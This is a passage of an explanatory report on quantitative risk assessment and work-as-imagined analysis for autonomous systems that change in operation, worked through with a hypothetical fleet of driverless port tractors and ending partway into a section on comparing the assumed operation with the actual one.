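# Quantitative risk assessment and work-as-imagined analysis for autonomous systems that change in operation

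## Risk assessment, work as imagined and the ways an autonomous system changes

A quantitative risk assessment (QRA), which many engineers call a probabilistic risk assessment, estimates in numbers how often a system will cause harm and how severe the harm will be. A work-as-imagined analysis examines how designers and managers expect an operation to run and how procedures describe it. Both describe one design, in one setting, at one time, which suits a machine that stays as it was built. An autonomous system, which senses its surroundings and chooses its actions with little or no human steering, often changes in operation. Developers update the software, some systems keep learning while they work, and people nearby change their habits once they know how the machine behaves. Any of these changes can make an approved assessment out of date.

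Quantitative risk analysis spread slowly. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave such a low probability of landing astronauts on the moon and returning them safely that NASA abandoned the method until after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. By then the nuclear industry had adopted it, following the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

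### The steps of the calculation

Kaplan and Garrick (1981) quantified risk by asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 specialists, still starts from these three questions. In its guide to the method, the US offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE, 2017), advises analysts to keep the three answers together for each scenario rather than reduce them to a single figure for expected loss. A manager who wants to prevent an accident has to know the events that lead up to it.

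A hypothetical port runs 50 driverless tractors that haul containers between the quay and the stacks. All its figures are assumed, to keep the arithmetic simple. Each tractor works 6,000 hours a year, so the fleet works 300,000. Cameras feed a detector, which is software trained on example images to recognise people, and the tractor brakes when the detector reports someone ahead. A separate scanner measures the distance to any object in front and stops the tractor when that distance falls below a set limit. A barrier is anything that stops a hazardous sequence of events from arising or from ending in harm. The scanner is a guard, which is a simple barrier that is separate from the autonomous function, overrides it at a set limit and stays the same when the function changes.

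The analyst first lists the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that can cause harm without anything else having to go wrong. This example uses only one, a tractor that keeps moving towards a worker in its path, because one is enough to show the method. A full assessment of the port would also cover falling containers, battery fires and collisions between vehicles.

The next step is to model the sequences of events that lead to harm. Teaching material from the University of Idaho describes an event tree as following events forward in time from an initiating event, through the protective actions, to the consequences. At the port, the initiating event is a worker stepping into a tractor's path. Safety engineers call this a demand, because a safety function now has to work. The tree then branches on whether the detector recognises the worker, whether the scanner stops the tractor, and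 whether a collision kills the worker. Under the simplifying assumption that the tractor always stops in time if either the detector or the scanner works, only one path ends in a death.

| Event on the fatal path | Assumed figure | Resulting frequency per operating hour | Expected number per year, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker enters the path | 0.02 per operating hour | 2 × 10⁻² | 6,000 |
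| The detector misses the worker | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 |
| The scanner fails to stop the tractor | 1 in 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.06 |
| The collision kills | 1 in 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 |

Multiplying down the table gives 1 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per operating hour, or one death in ten million hours. For this fleet that means one death in about 33 years.

The multiplication is valid only if each probability holds given the events before it in the sequence, as Stamatelatos and colleagues explain. The scanner's 1 in 100 must therefore be its failure rate when the detector has already missed someone, which may differ from its ordinary failure rate. According to NASA's training slides, *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*, one shared cause can defeat two similar components together. A camera and a scanner are less alike than two identical valves, but rain could still impair both.

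Where good data exist, the analyst estimates the probability directly from them. Where they do not, the analyst usually builds a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted "top event", such as the scanner failing to stop the tractor, and works down through its causes to basic events that need no further explanation. Logical gates join the levels. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, and when the probabilities are small, adding them gives a close approximation. An AND gate means all the causes must occur together, and if they are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Suppose dirt blinds the scanner on 0.6% of demands, a technician has set its stopping distance too short on 0.3%, and its stop circuit is faulty on 0.1%. The OR gate then gives the 1 in 100 shown in the table.

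With the detector included, the tree has three minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. Each pairs a missed detection with one of the scanner's three faults. Their probabilities are 6, 3 and 1 in a million, so a worker who steps out has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision, and dirt accounts for most of that risk. An analyst can also treat one event as certain and recalculate. With the scanner disconnected, the death rate rises a hundredfold. Stamatelatos and colleagues caution that a fault tree contains only the faults its analyst judged realistic. This limitation matters more for a system that changes than for a fixed one.

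A bow-tie diagram combines the two kinds of tree, with the critical event in the centre, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, in *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, describe it as the typical form of a traditional risk model.

Finally, the analyst compares the result with a limit. In aviation, the limit is often a target level of safety, the highest acceptable probability of a given harm per unit of exposure. Denney and Pai (2024) give the example of one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. The port's limit is 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per operating hour, five times the estimate of 1 × 10⁻⁷, and the regulator approves the fleet. The approved estimate becomes the baseline risk with which later estimates are compared.

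The factor of five is less certain than it looks. BSEE states that nobody can, in general, prove that the risk of a complex real system is below a threshold. It therefore wants the numbers to be accompanied by a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. That evidence includes commitments to build and run the system as the calculation assumes. The inputs may also be poorly supported. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models autonomous vehicles at road junctions with perception failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and accidents are visibly more probable with the higher value. The tractor's detector figure is comparable to these values, but they are also assumptions and don't show how often a real detector misses a person.

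### The operation behind the numbers

Every figure in the table also depends on assumptions about how people work at the port. Work as imagined is the operation as designers and managers suppose it goes and as procedures describe it; work as done is how people carry it out. *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, by Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, traces both terms to ergonomics. It describes work as done as the direct experience of those who do the work, whose understanding is detailed and whose priorities lie with the job at hand, and it treats neither version as the right one. This is useful because, according to an article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, an analyst who takes the imagined version as correct will look for deviations from it, and people usually notice differences in only one direction. At the port, the imagined version has workers crossing at marked points and technicians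 cleaning the scanners before each shift. The demand rate of 0.02 and the scanner's 1 in 100 both depend on it. Workers may instead cross wherever the stacks leave a gap. They may also wave to one another when a tractor comes round a blind corner, a precaution that appears in neither the procedures nor the calculation.

### What can change

Analysts mostly do this work before a system enters service. Utne and colleagues observe that industry uses most current risk analysis methods in the design phase and not to control risk during operation. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025) observes in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* that software designers and architects have also traditionally estimated risk at design time, although the risk of a system that adapts may change afterwards. For such a system, the analyst's first task is to list what can change, who causes each change, how fast it happens,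 who would know about it, and which number in the risk assessment it affects. The entries below are judgements about the hypothetical port.

| Change | Who or what causes it | How fast | Who would know | Numbers it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in service | The system itself, under a procedure that the developer wrote | Minutes to weeks | The developer, if it records each version | Detector misses |
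| Update by the developer | The developer | Overnight, across the fleet | The developer; the operator and regulator only if the developer tells them | Detector misses, and through route and speed also demands and the fatal share of collisions |
| New conditions around a fixed model | Weather, building works, other firms' traffic | Hours to years | Yard staff notice the conditions, but seldom their effect on the detector | Detector misses, demands, scanner failures |
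| Relaxed settings and barriers | The operator's managers and technicians | A moment for each step, months for the sum | Whoever made the adjustment | Scanner failures, and through speed the fatal share |
| People adapting to the machine | Yard workers and remote supervisors | Weeks to months | The people themselves and perhaps their foremen | Demands, detector misses |

**Learning in service.** Suppose the software retunes the detector every night on images from the day's work. Nearly all of them show workers in reflective vests, so the detector gets better at detecting people in vests and perhaps worse at detecting a visiting truck driver in a dark coat. If its miss rate over all encounters rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250, the estimate would climb to 4 × 10⁻⁷, just under the limit. The developer chose the learning procedure but not its results, so nobody would have decided on that change.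 A version is one fixed state of the software, the learned model and the settings, so each night's retuning makes a new version. A system can also adjust itself without learning. Mahdavi Hezavehi defines a self-adaptive system as a managed system that does the job and a managing system that monitors and reconfigures it to meet set goals. A tractor that raises its own speed limit in clear weather fits that definition even if its detector never learns.

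**Updates by the developer.** An update is the easiest of these changes to trace because it leaves a date and a file. It also reaches all 50 tractors at once. If a faulty release raised the miss rate to 1 in 100, the estimate would rise to 1 × 10⁻⁶, twice the limit. People in the yard might notice little difference, because the fleet would miss about one worker a week instead of one every two months, and the scanner would catch nearly all of them. An update can also affect a number that does not belong to the altered component. For example, a new route planner that sends tractors past the canteen raises the demand rate without changing the detector. The specialists whose workshop discussions Morozov and colleagues summarise thought that over-the-air updates allow steady improvement but bring risks to stability and security, and they called for rigorous automated testing. Their view is informed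 opinion and does not measure how often updates go wrong.

**New conditions around a fixed model.** Here the developer has frozen the learned model, so the same image always produces the same answer, but the images change with conditions outside the system, such as the weather, the traffic or the people near it. Denney and Pai call a change in these conditions operating environment drift, or environment drift for short. It can change the miss rate because the miss rate is an average over conditions. Suppose the detector misses 1 worker in 2,000 in good light and 11 in 2,000 on wet nights, and a tenth of all encounters happen on wet nights. The average is then the assumed 1 in 1,000. If a new shipping schedule moves half of the encounters to wet nights, the average becomes 3 in 1,000 and the estimated death rate triples. A comparison of software versions would show no difference, because no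 one has changed the code.

The analyst can guard against part of this by writing down an operating domain, the conditions in which the system is approved to operate. The new schedule might still fall within that domain, because wet nights were included from the start and only their share has grown.

**Relaxed settings and barriers.** Morozov and colleagues report that mobile robots in warehouses often halt when people are near, which disrupts the flow of work. A port manager with a ship waiting will also feel pressure to avoid such delays. A technician might shorten the scanner's stopping distance to end the nuisance stops, and when no accident follows, someone might shorten it again a month later. Denney and Pai call this practical drift, a gradual loss of safety margin through changes inside the system or its use, each of which seems harmless at the time. Their example is an aircraft that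 taxis by itself, with a neural network estimating its position from camera images. To clear the runway sooner in good weather, an operator lets the aircraft stray further from the centreline before the network hands over control. Denney and Pai describe this as a trade-off between performance and safety, not sabotage, and compare it to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit.

The tractor figures show why a record without accidents reassures people too much. If the relaxed scanner fails 1 time in 20 instead of 1 in 100, the estimate rises to the limit, 5 × 10⁻⁷. But the fleet needs the scanner only about six times a year, after the detector's misses, so even the weakened scanner lets through only one collision every three or four years on average. The manager can see a long stretch without an accident and wrongly conclude that the shorter distance is as safe as the old one.

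Workers who have watched a tractor stop for them a hundred times have good reason to expect it to stop again, and they may begin to cross in front of it to save a walk. If the demand rate triples to 0.06 per hour, the estimated death rate triples too. The new demands may also be harder to meet, because a person who trusts the machine steps out closer to it. Some workers may instead keep well clear. Control room supervisors also change, and Morozov and colleagues list over-reliance on automation, loss of skill and disengagement among the dangers for people who oversee a system. The example assumes that yard workers behave similarly. The tractors' logs would show the extra braking if someone counted stops per operating hour and asked why the count had risen.

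Whether such a change is practical drift or environment drift depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. The port's own supervisors are part of how the operator uses the tractors, so their growing inattention is practical drift. Visiting drivers are part of the environment, so their short cuts count as environment drift. The analyst should set the boundary early because it also determines who has to watch for the change. The port can retrain its supervisors, but it may learn of the visitors' habits only by observing them.

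A developer's promise to freeze the model therefore covers less than it may seem to. Freezing stops the model from learning in service and from being updated while the freeze lasts. The weather, the technicians and the people in the yard can still change how the tractor behaves, as can any software that adjusts its speed or settings around the model. The tractor's behaviour can change in every way that matters to a worker in its path, even while its detector remains bit-for-bit identical to the one the regulator approved.

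The effects of these changes also multiply. The demand rate, the miss rate or the scanner's failure rate could rise almost fivefold on its own before the estimate reached the limit. The share of collisions that kill could not push the estimate over the limit on its own, because it can at most double. Suppose that, with the model frozen, workers cross 50% more often, a wet winter doubles the detector's misses and a shorter stopping distance doubles the scanner's failures. The estimate becomes 0.03 × 0.002 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per operating hour. This is over the limit, although no single number has more than doubled and each person who could have noticed a change saw only one of the three.

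## Where a risk calculation assumes a fixed design

The port's estimate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per operating hour assumes that the tractors in the yard are the ones the analyst studied, that their failure rates stay constant, that the detector and the scanner fail independently, that the event tree contains every way a tractor can kill someone, and that past records describe the future. Every kind of change listed earlier can make any of these assumptions false, as these examples from the hypothetical port show.

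| Change | The system analysed is the one running | Rates are constant | Barriers fail independently | The list of scenarios is complete | Past data describe the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in service | Each night's retuning makes a new version | Misses rise or fall from night to night | The developer trains the detector on the scanner's stops, so it acquires the scanner's blind spots | Tractors learn to squeeze past parked trucks | Records describe last month's detector |
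| Update by the developer | The assessment covers an older release | Misses jump overnight | A release feeds scanner readings into the detector, so one fault misleads both | Tractors can now restart by themselves after a stop | Records describe the old release |
| New conditions | The site differs from the one in the assessment | Misses follow weather and season | Heavy rain impairs camera and scanner together | Builders leave an open trench beside the route | Last summer's records contain few wet nights |
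| Relaxed settings and barriers | The stopping distance is shorter than the approved one | Scanner failures rise with each adjustment | A hurried technician cleans neither camera nor scanner | Staff tow tractors with the scanner switched off | Records come from the old stopping distance |
| People adapting | Workers no longer cross where the procedures say | Demands climb as trust grows | People step out too close for either device to help | Workers ride on the tractors | Early records show cautious workers |

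### Versions and rates

An analyst works from a description of the system, and engineers may alter the system afterwards. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) recall finding errors in a risk assessment, then learning that the designers had already fixed the problem. Because the analysts had plainly studied an older design, the three researchers had little confidence in the rest of the analysis. They therefore want a record of exactly which version each part of an assessment describes.

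A detector that retunes itself every night needs more than one such record. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, notes that engineers have largely treated software as static, and argues that for a self-learning system they should map each round of learning against the initial operation. Suppose each night's retuning raises the miss rate by half a percent of its current value. A check against the previous night would find almost no change, but after 365 nights the miss rate would be about six times its initial value, and the port's estimate would exceed its limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

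If rates are constant, the analyst can multiply an hourly figure by the fleet's 300,000 hours to get the year's risk. If the miss rate instead climbs steadily from 1 in 1,000 in January to 1 in 250 in December, it averages 2.5 in 1,000 over the year. A review that uses this average gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, although the rate has reached 4 × 10⁻⁷ by December.

Even a method that specialists have adapted for AI can assume a fixed design. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) applies four established techniques to a small driverless vehicle in a factory. Chambers works for the science division of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, but does not speak for it. In one illustrative worksheet, Chambers assumes that concept drift, a growing mismatch between what a model learned and the conditions it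 now meets, causes a dangerous navigation error once in ten years. This is a single rate, even though the mismatch grows over time. Chambers does warn that reassessment at fixed intervals or after set triggers can miss some risks that vary over time.

The three modest changes combined earlier took the estimate just over the limit, and larger changes take it much further. Suppose that encounters with workers at the port double, the detector's misses triple and the scanner's failures rise fivefold.

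| What changes | Approved figure | New figure | Estimate if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers entering the path, per hour | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Detector misses | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Scanner failures | 1 in 100 | 5 in 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All of these together | | | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The combined estimate is 0.04 × 0.003 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 3 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per operating hour. This is 30 times the baseline and six times the limit. Across the fleet, it means almost one death a year instead of one in 33 years. Yet no single change would take the estimate over the limit, and again each person who might notice a change sees only one of them.

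### Barriers that fail together

The next calculation barely changes the headline rates. Suppose a tenth of the detector's misses have a cause that also disables the scanner, such as mud thrown over the front of the tractor. The scanner then fails in that 10% of misses and in 1% of the remaining 90%, or 10.9% of all misses. The estimate becomes 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.109 × 0.5, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, which is 11 times the baseline and more than twice the limit.

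Separate records for the two components would not reveal the problem. The detector still misses 1 worker in 1,000, and the scanner's failure rate over all demands rises only from 1% to 1.01%, because the extra failures fall on about 1 demand in 10,000. In the fault tree, however, the shared cause is a minimal cut set by itself, with a probability of 100 in a million per demand, compared with a total of 10 in a million for the three pairs of faults in the original tree.

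A much weaker link would use up the port's whole margin if about 4% of the detector's misses shared a cause with a scanner failure. The fleet has about six misses a year, so that would be about one shared failure every four years. To find it, someone would have to examine both devices after each miss.

Weather can make the two barriers more likely to fail together, even without a fault that disables both. In the earlier example, a tenth of encounters fell on wet nights, when the detector was 11 times as likely to miss someone. Suppose the scanner also depends on the weather, failing on 1 demand in 200 in good conditions and 11 in 200 on wet nights. Both averages still equal the approved figures. But most of the detector's misses happen on the nights when the scanner is least reliable, so the true risk is 3.25 times the baseline, even if the two devices fail independently on any given night.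 If a new shipping schedule then moves half of the encounters to wet nights, the risk rises to about 15 times the baseline, compared with three times when rain did not affect the scanner.

The most common flaw that Rae and colleagues have seen in probability calculations is mishandled dependence. In one assessment, analysts gave a mechanical containment system a 1 in 10⁷² chance of failing when needed, because they assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. Multiplying a one-in-a-million failure probability across twelve bolts gives that figure, but one bad batch of steel could weaken them all. Rae and colleagues also cite a review of 609 aircraft accident and incident reports that confirmed common causes in 11% of them. They treat this evidence as circumstantial because accident reports seldom refer back to the original risk assessment.

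The factory vehicle's safety margin depends on its protective layers failing independently. In one worksheet, Chambers assumes one navigation error in ten years and multiplies this frequency by the failure probabilities of four layers. These are anomaly detection software (0.1), a remote operator (0.1), a separate laser-based collision avoidance system (0.01) and a hard-wired stop button that someone has to press (0.1). The result is one collision in a million years, against a target of one in 100,000 years. Chambers notes that the anomaly software may share the navigation software's weaknesses if developers trained both on similar data. If it always failed when the navigation software did, the margin would vanish. The remote operator and the stop button both rely on an attentive person, and if one tired supervisor were also responsible for both, the estimate would miss the target.

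Valiaveedu concludes that analysts should treat AI as a dependent failure mode. He suggests running a simple deterministic system, which this report calls a guard, alongside it. The guard does not share the AI's software or training data, but both still operate in the same rain and mud and depend on the same technician.

### Missing scenarios and old records

Later events can show that a list of hazards is incomplete, although nobody can prove that a list is complete. Rae and colleagues describe a study that compared hazard analyses for several chemical plants with the plants' accident and incident records over the following years. The study found significant gaps, and the analysts had done best at identifying physical failures and worst at identifying management and design problems. A study of construction projects also found significant gaps when it compared each hazard analysis with the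 hazards that were foreseeable from industry experience.

A system that changes can add a scenario after the analyst has finished. The port's tree starts when a worker steps into the path of a moving tractor. Suppose an update lets stopped tractors restart by themselves, and a mechanic is crouching in front of one, below the scanner's beam. No branch of the tree covers this, so it contributes nothing to the estimate. If a tractor restarted into someone once in a million operating hours and half of those collisions were fatal, this would add 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which equals the limit for the entire fleet. Every component might still meet its specification, because the developer designed the tractors to restart. Rae and colleagues list the assumption that designed behaviour is safe as a separate flaw.

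Industry-wide historical records offer a larger sample, while local records fit the site better, and Rae and colleagues warn that preferring either can be wrong. When a system keeps changing, even local records become outdated. The port has about 6,000 demands a year, but a detector that retunes itself every night handles only about 16 before the next version replaces it. The analyst can pool the year's records, which describe a mixture of versions no longer in use, or use only last night's, which provide almost no data.

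Conditions outside the machine can also exceed those its designers planned for. The designers of the Fukushima nuclear plant provided for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. Modelling suggested that 15.7 metres was credible, and a wave of 14 metres caused the accident. According to Rae and colleagues, better information about the environment existed, but the design basis did not reflect it.

### How accurate the estimate was to begin with

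Rae and colleagues questioned the baseline itself, examining whether QRA figures can be trusted even for ordinary systems. They surveyed real assessment reports to see what people use them for, and inferred three claims that those uses depend on. Real-world accuracy means that the estimate of total risk is accurate enough to support correct decisions, such as whether the risk is below a limit. Cost-effective usefulness means that a QRA improves safety measurably more than a similar analysis without numbers. Plain usefulness means that a QRA brings some benefit, though not necessarily more than other methods.

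Testing a QRA's accuracy directly would require many copies of the same project and perhaps 30 years of operation. If a QRA predicts one accident in a million years at a single plant, 40 years without one provide almost no evidence that it was right. Rae and colleagues therefore tested whether different teams applying the same method to the same plant get similar answers, as they should if the method is accurate.

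In three European benchmark exercises, teams used the same source data to estimate the likelihood of the same event, civilian deaths from a gas release. Their estimates commonly differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and by as much as a million. Rae and colleagues conclude that the claim that quantitative risk assessment is accurate is false. They consider it plausible but untested that the method is useful enough to justify its cost, because practitioners who see value in the numbers have no comparison group. They also find it plausible that the method is useful in some way, but argue that this alone would not justify something so elaborate and expensive.

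The verdict on accuracy is well supported for the purpose that matters most at the port, which is showing that a system meets a limit. Rae and colleagues point out that this requires the error to be smaller than the gap between the estimate and the limit. At the port, that gap is a factor of five. However, the teams in the benchmark exercises could choose their own methods, so a regulator who prescribed one method might get closer agreement, though the agreed answer could still be wrong.

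*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports how seven teams analysed the same ammonia store between 1998 and 2001. The teams visited the site, questioned its staff and agreed a set of common scenarios. Their estimates for the rupture of one ten-inch pipe still ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, a factor of 20,000. The teams used different failure data, but they also considered different lengths of pipe, from 10 to 900 metres. One team assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed that it was always in use. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what the plant consisted of and how people ran it, which are the facts that change when a system changes.

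A team's own error bars are a poor guide to how uncertain its estimate is. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier exercise in which each team's error range was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

Later research offers little to overturn these findings. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, still found comparatively little academic work on the validity of quantitative risk analysis, although several industries use it widely. Newer tests tend to examine one component of the analysis. HSE (2022) presented a comparison in which teams from several countries predicted how ammonia spreads through the air and checked the results against field measurements, which the earlier benchmarks could not do. Some predictions agreed well, but outliers gave one group of models an overall spread of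 one to two orders of magnitude in concentration. The comparison covered only the consequences of a release, not how often releases occur, which is harder to observe.

### Grading an assessment by its flaws

Nobody can check the final number, so Rae and colleagues propose checking how analysts produced it. Their maturity model sorts flaws into levels by how badly each can undermine an assessment. An assessment reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws in the levels below. The port examples here do not come from their paper.

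| Level | Meaning | Examples of flaws | Example at the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: unrepeatable | Nobody can reconstruct how the analysts reached the result | No unique identifier for versioned documents; no stated system boundary | The report does not say which detector version it covers |
| Two: invalid | Flaws in the analysis greatly outweigh the uncertainty it investigates | Wrong description of the system; omitted software or human causes; ignored ageing | The report relies on a stopping distance that technicians have since shortened |
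| Three: valid but inaccurate | Flaws may distort the result but probably do not dominate it | False independence; old data used without asking whether they apply; no way to keep the assessment current | The analyst multiplies detector and scanner failures without looking for shared causes |
| Four: accurate but challengeable | Competent experts can still disagree about some features | Controversial extrapolation; assumptions that no credible source can settle | Experts dispute whether warehouse data apply to a port |
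| Omega: ideal | No criticism or new scientific finding could undermine the result | None | Nobody can reach this level |

The researchers checked the model against nine published peer reviews of risk assessments, on subjects from nuclear reactors to gluten in food. All but two of the flaws appeared in at least one review, so the list is realistic. It is harder to judge whether the list is complete, because the researchers added each new flaw they found. They also assigned the levels using their own judgement. They put false independence at level three, where flaws should not dominate the result, but a modest shared cause multiplied the port's risk by 11.

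Flaws in keeping an assessment valid over time appear at level three, among the shortfalls in recommendations. An assessment has such a flaw if it omits instructions to track its assumptions, confirm estimates by observation where needed, or keep the analysis current. Rae and colleagues call a QRA a "snapshot" that becomes outdated because the real system diverges from the modelled one, interactions between people and technology invalidate technical assumptions, and protective measures become more or less effective. In two of the nine peer reviews, reviewers complained that an assessment had no means of staying current.

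Level three seems too lenient for this last flaw when a system changes in operation. Suppose a careful analyst produces a level-three assessment of the tractors with no arrangement for updating it. After a few months of nightly retuning and shortened stopping distances, the report describes a system that no longer exists, which is a level-two flaw and makes the assessment invalid. If the report also does not identify the detector version, a reviewer cannot tell that the assessment is out of date.

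### The case for doing it anyway

Defenders of QRA mostly do not defend the total risk figure it produces. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, Apostolakis (2003) says that analysts use QRA to understand how a system can fail and to decide which failures matter most. Apostolakis, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had advised the US nuclear regulator, wrote the paper to answer critics in the press and in campaign groups.

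His best evidence is that QRAs have found risks that traditional methods missed. Engineers had used a qualitative method to list 313 failure scenarios for the space shuttle's auxiliary power units, and had marked 106 as critical. In a QRA, 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those were not among the 106. At an incinerator for chemical weapons in Tooele, Utah, analysts working while the plant was under construction found that vapour could build up and ignite in a furnace airlock, and that this scenario dominated the risk to workers. The operators then added a vent and limited how long items could stay in the airlock.

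Critics also say that highly uncertain results are useless. Apostolakis replies that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it, and that decisions improve when experts have set it out and others have reviewed it. He insists that decisions should be risk-informed, not risk-based, so that the numbers supplement traditional requirements such as safety margins and backup systems without replacing them. Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, also defends quantification, and asks analysts to assess the dependencies among events and use evidence from near misses.

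Apostolakis defends the accuracy of QRA by citing an early shuttle assessment that put the chance of losing the vehicle between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76 flights. By 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or 1 in 57. Two losses are quite compatible with the upper end of that range, so his claim that the estimate had the right order of magnitude is fair. The shuttle is a favourable case, though, because it failed often enough for anyone to check the estimate. An estimate for a fleet expected to have one fatal accident in 33 years can't be checked in the same way.

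The defence is weakest for software, which is where it matters most for a driverless tractor. Apostolakis lists software failures, human errors during accidents, safety culture and design errors as things that QRA handles badly or not at all. He praises analysts for refusing to assign failure rates to software on dubious assumptions, and relies instead on testing and diverse programs. The tractor's detector is software, and its miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is the smallest probability in the calculation. The port could measure a miss rate on real encounters, which would be better than using the speculative models he had in mind, but the measurement would apply only to one version of the detector in one set of conditions.

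Rae and colleagues would also keep QRA. They believe that, done well, it probably helps people design safer systems, and that a well-regulated process has to assess the absolute size of a risk somehow. Assessments without numbers have many of the same flaws. They advise being sceptical about any particular QRA, concentrating on finding ways to manage risk, and not relying too much on the accuracy of the total. But regulators need an absolute figure, and QRA cannot supply one with the required accuracy.

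### Which uses survive a change in behaviour

JPT's *Quantitative Risk Assessments Are Useful but Have Limitations*, an article on an oil industry paper, lists the effect of change among the things QRA handles poorly, along with day-to-day and emerging risks. How much a change matters depends on whether the result is used to rank risks, compare designs or check that a system meets an absolute limit.

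Risk rankings are more consistent between teams than risk totals, at least for a plant that stays the same. Six of the seven ammonia teams calculated probabilities, and Lauridsen and colleagues report good agreement among them on the most and least likely events, although the teams' frequency estimates differed. However, four of the six ranked failure of the ship's unloading arm first, while another gave that event a frequency more than a thousand times lower than the highest estimate. The seventh team counted barriers instead of calculating probabilities, and its ranking could not be compared with the others.

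A change keeps a ranking intact only if it affects all the entries alike. If more workers cross the yard, the risk from every scanner fault rises in the same proportion, but shortened stopping distances affect the entries unequally. In the original fault tree, dirt caused 60% of scanner failures and wrong distance settings caused 30%. If the fivefold rise in failures comes entirely from shortened distances, wrong settings now cause 86%. A manager who trusts the old ranking would spend money on cleaning even though the settings cause most of the failures.

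Errors common to two designs cancel out when the designs are compared, but the comparison can still be wrong if its result depends on an assumption that fails. Suppose the port can either add a second scanner of the same type or reduce speed enough to halve the share of collisions that are fatal. If all barriers fail independently, the second scanner cuts the risk a hundredfold, while the lower speed only halves it. If instead a tenth of the detector's misses share a cause that also disables every scanner, the second scanner cuts the risk by only about 8%, and the lower speed, which still halves it, becomes the better choice. The analyst can test for this dependence by repeating the comparison with a shared cause included.

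The same cancelling helps when one team recalculates the risk of one system over time. The 30-fold increase at the port depends only on the ratios of new figures to old, so it holds whatever the correct starting value. This argument rests on arithmetic, because the benchmark exercises did not test such recalculations. It fails if the change introduces a new scenario or a shared cause, because the old calculation has no figure for either that could be scaled up.

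A changing design most undermines the use of a QRA to show that risk is below an absolute limit, because that use depends on every assumption at once and on an accuracy that teams have not achieved even for fixed plants. The QRA can still support a conditional statement. Rae and colleagues cite the view that the usable product of a QRA is the relationship between its inputs and its result, and they warn that audiences tend to hear the result and forget the conditions. For the tractors, the full statement is that the risk stays below the limit while the detector misses fewer than 1 worker in 200, provided that the other figures hold, the barriers do not share a cause of failure and no scenario is missing. The port can monitor the miss rate and the other figures, but it has to look for shared causes and missing scenarios in other ways because neither is a number in the calculation.

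## Comparing the assumed operation with the actual one

An analyst can find some shared causes and missing scenarios by comparing the operation that the port's managers imagine with the one that its workers carry out. If the two differ, the risk calculation does not describe the actual yard, even when every tractor matches its approved version.

### Why practice moves away from the plan

French-speaking ergonomists distinguished the prescribed task from the actual activity in the 1950s. Erik Hollnagel later made the difference between work as imagined and work as done central to resilience engineering, a school of safety research that took shape in the 2000s. Its members study both how operations break down and how people keep them going under changing conditions. Hollnagel argues that no procedure can specify a job completely, so people always have to adjust it to the time, tools and information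 they have. The same adjustment may help get a ship unloaded on most nights and contribute to an accident on another.

Jens Rasmussen explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) why adjustments tend to go in one direction. He described an operation as moving within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push it away from economic failure and workers push it away from overload, and both pressures tend to move it towards the limit of safe operation. Where several barriers protect people, nobody notices the operation nearing that limit, as with the port's shortened stopping distances. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns work only while someone keeps pressing for safety. He preferred to make the limit visible and let people practise working near it.

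Denney and Pai apply the term "practical drift" to any gradual loss of margin inside a system, but it originally had a narrower meaning. Scott Snook, a US Army officer turned organisational researcher, used it in *Friendly Fire* (2000) to explain how two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Each unit had slowly replaced written procedures with habits that suited its own work. Inside the no-fly zone, for example, the helicopter crews used a different identification code from the one the fighter pilots expected. These habits worked while the units had little contact, but when they met, each acted as though the others were following the written rules. At the port, technicians who shorten the stopping distance might similarly assume that workers still cross at the marked points, while workers who cross elsewhere might assume that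 the scanner still stops a tractor early.

### Making the comparison

The analyst first writes down the assumed operation by working out what people would have to do for each number in the calculation to be right. For example, the scanner's failure rate of 1 in 100 is right only if technicians clean the scanner, set it correctly and leave it switched on. Each statement has to be specific enough that an observer could find it false, such as "a technician wipes each scanner before each shift" rather than "technicians maintain the scanners".

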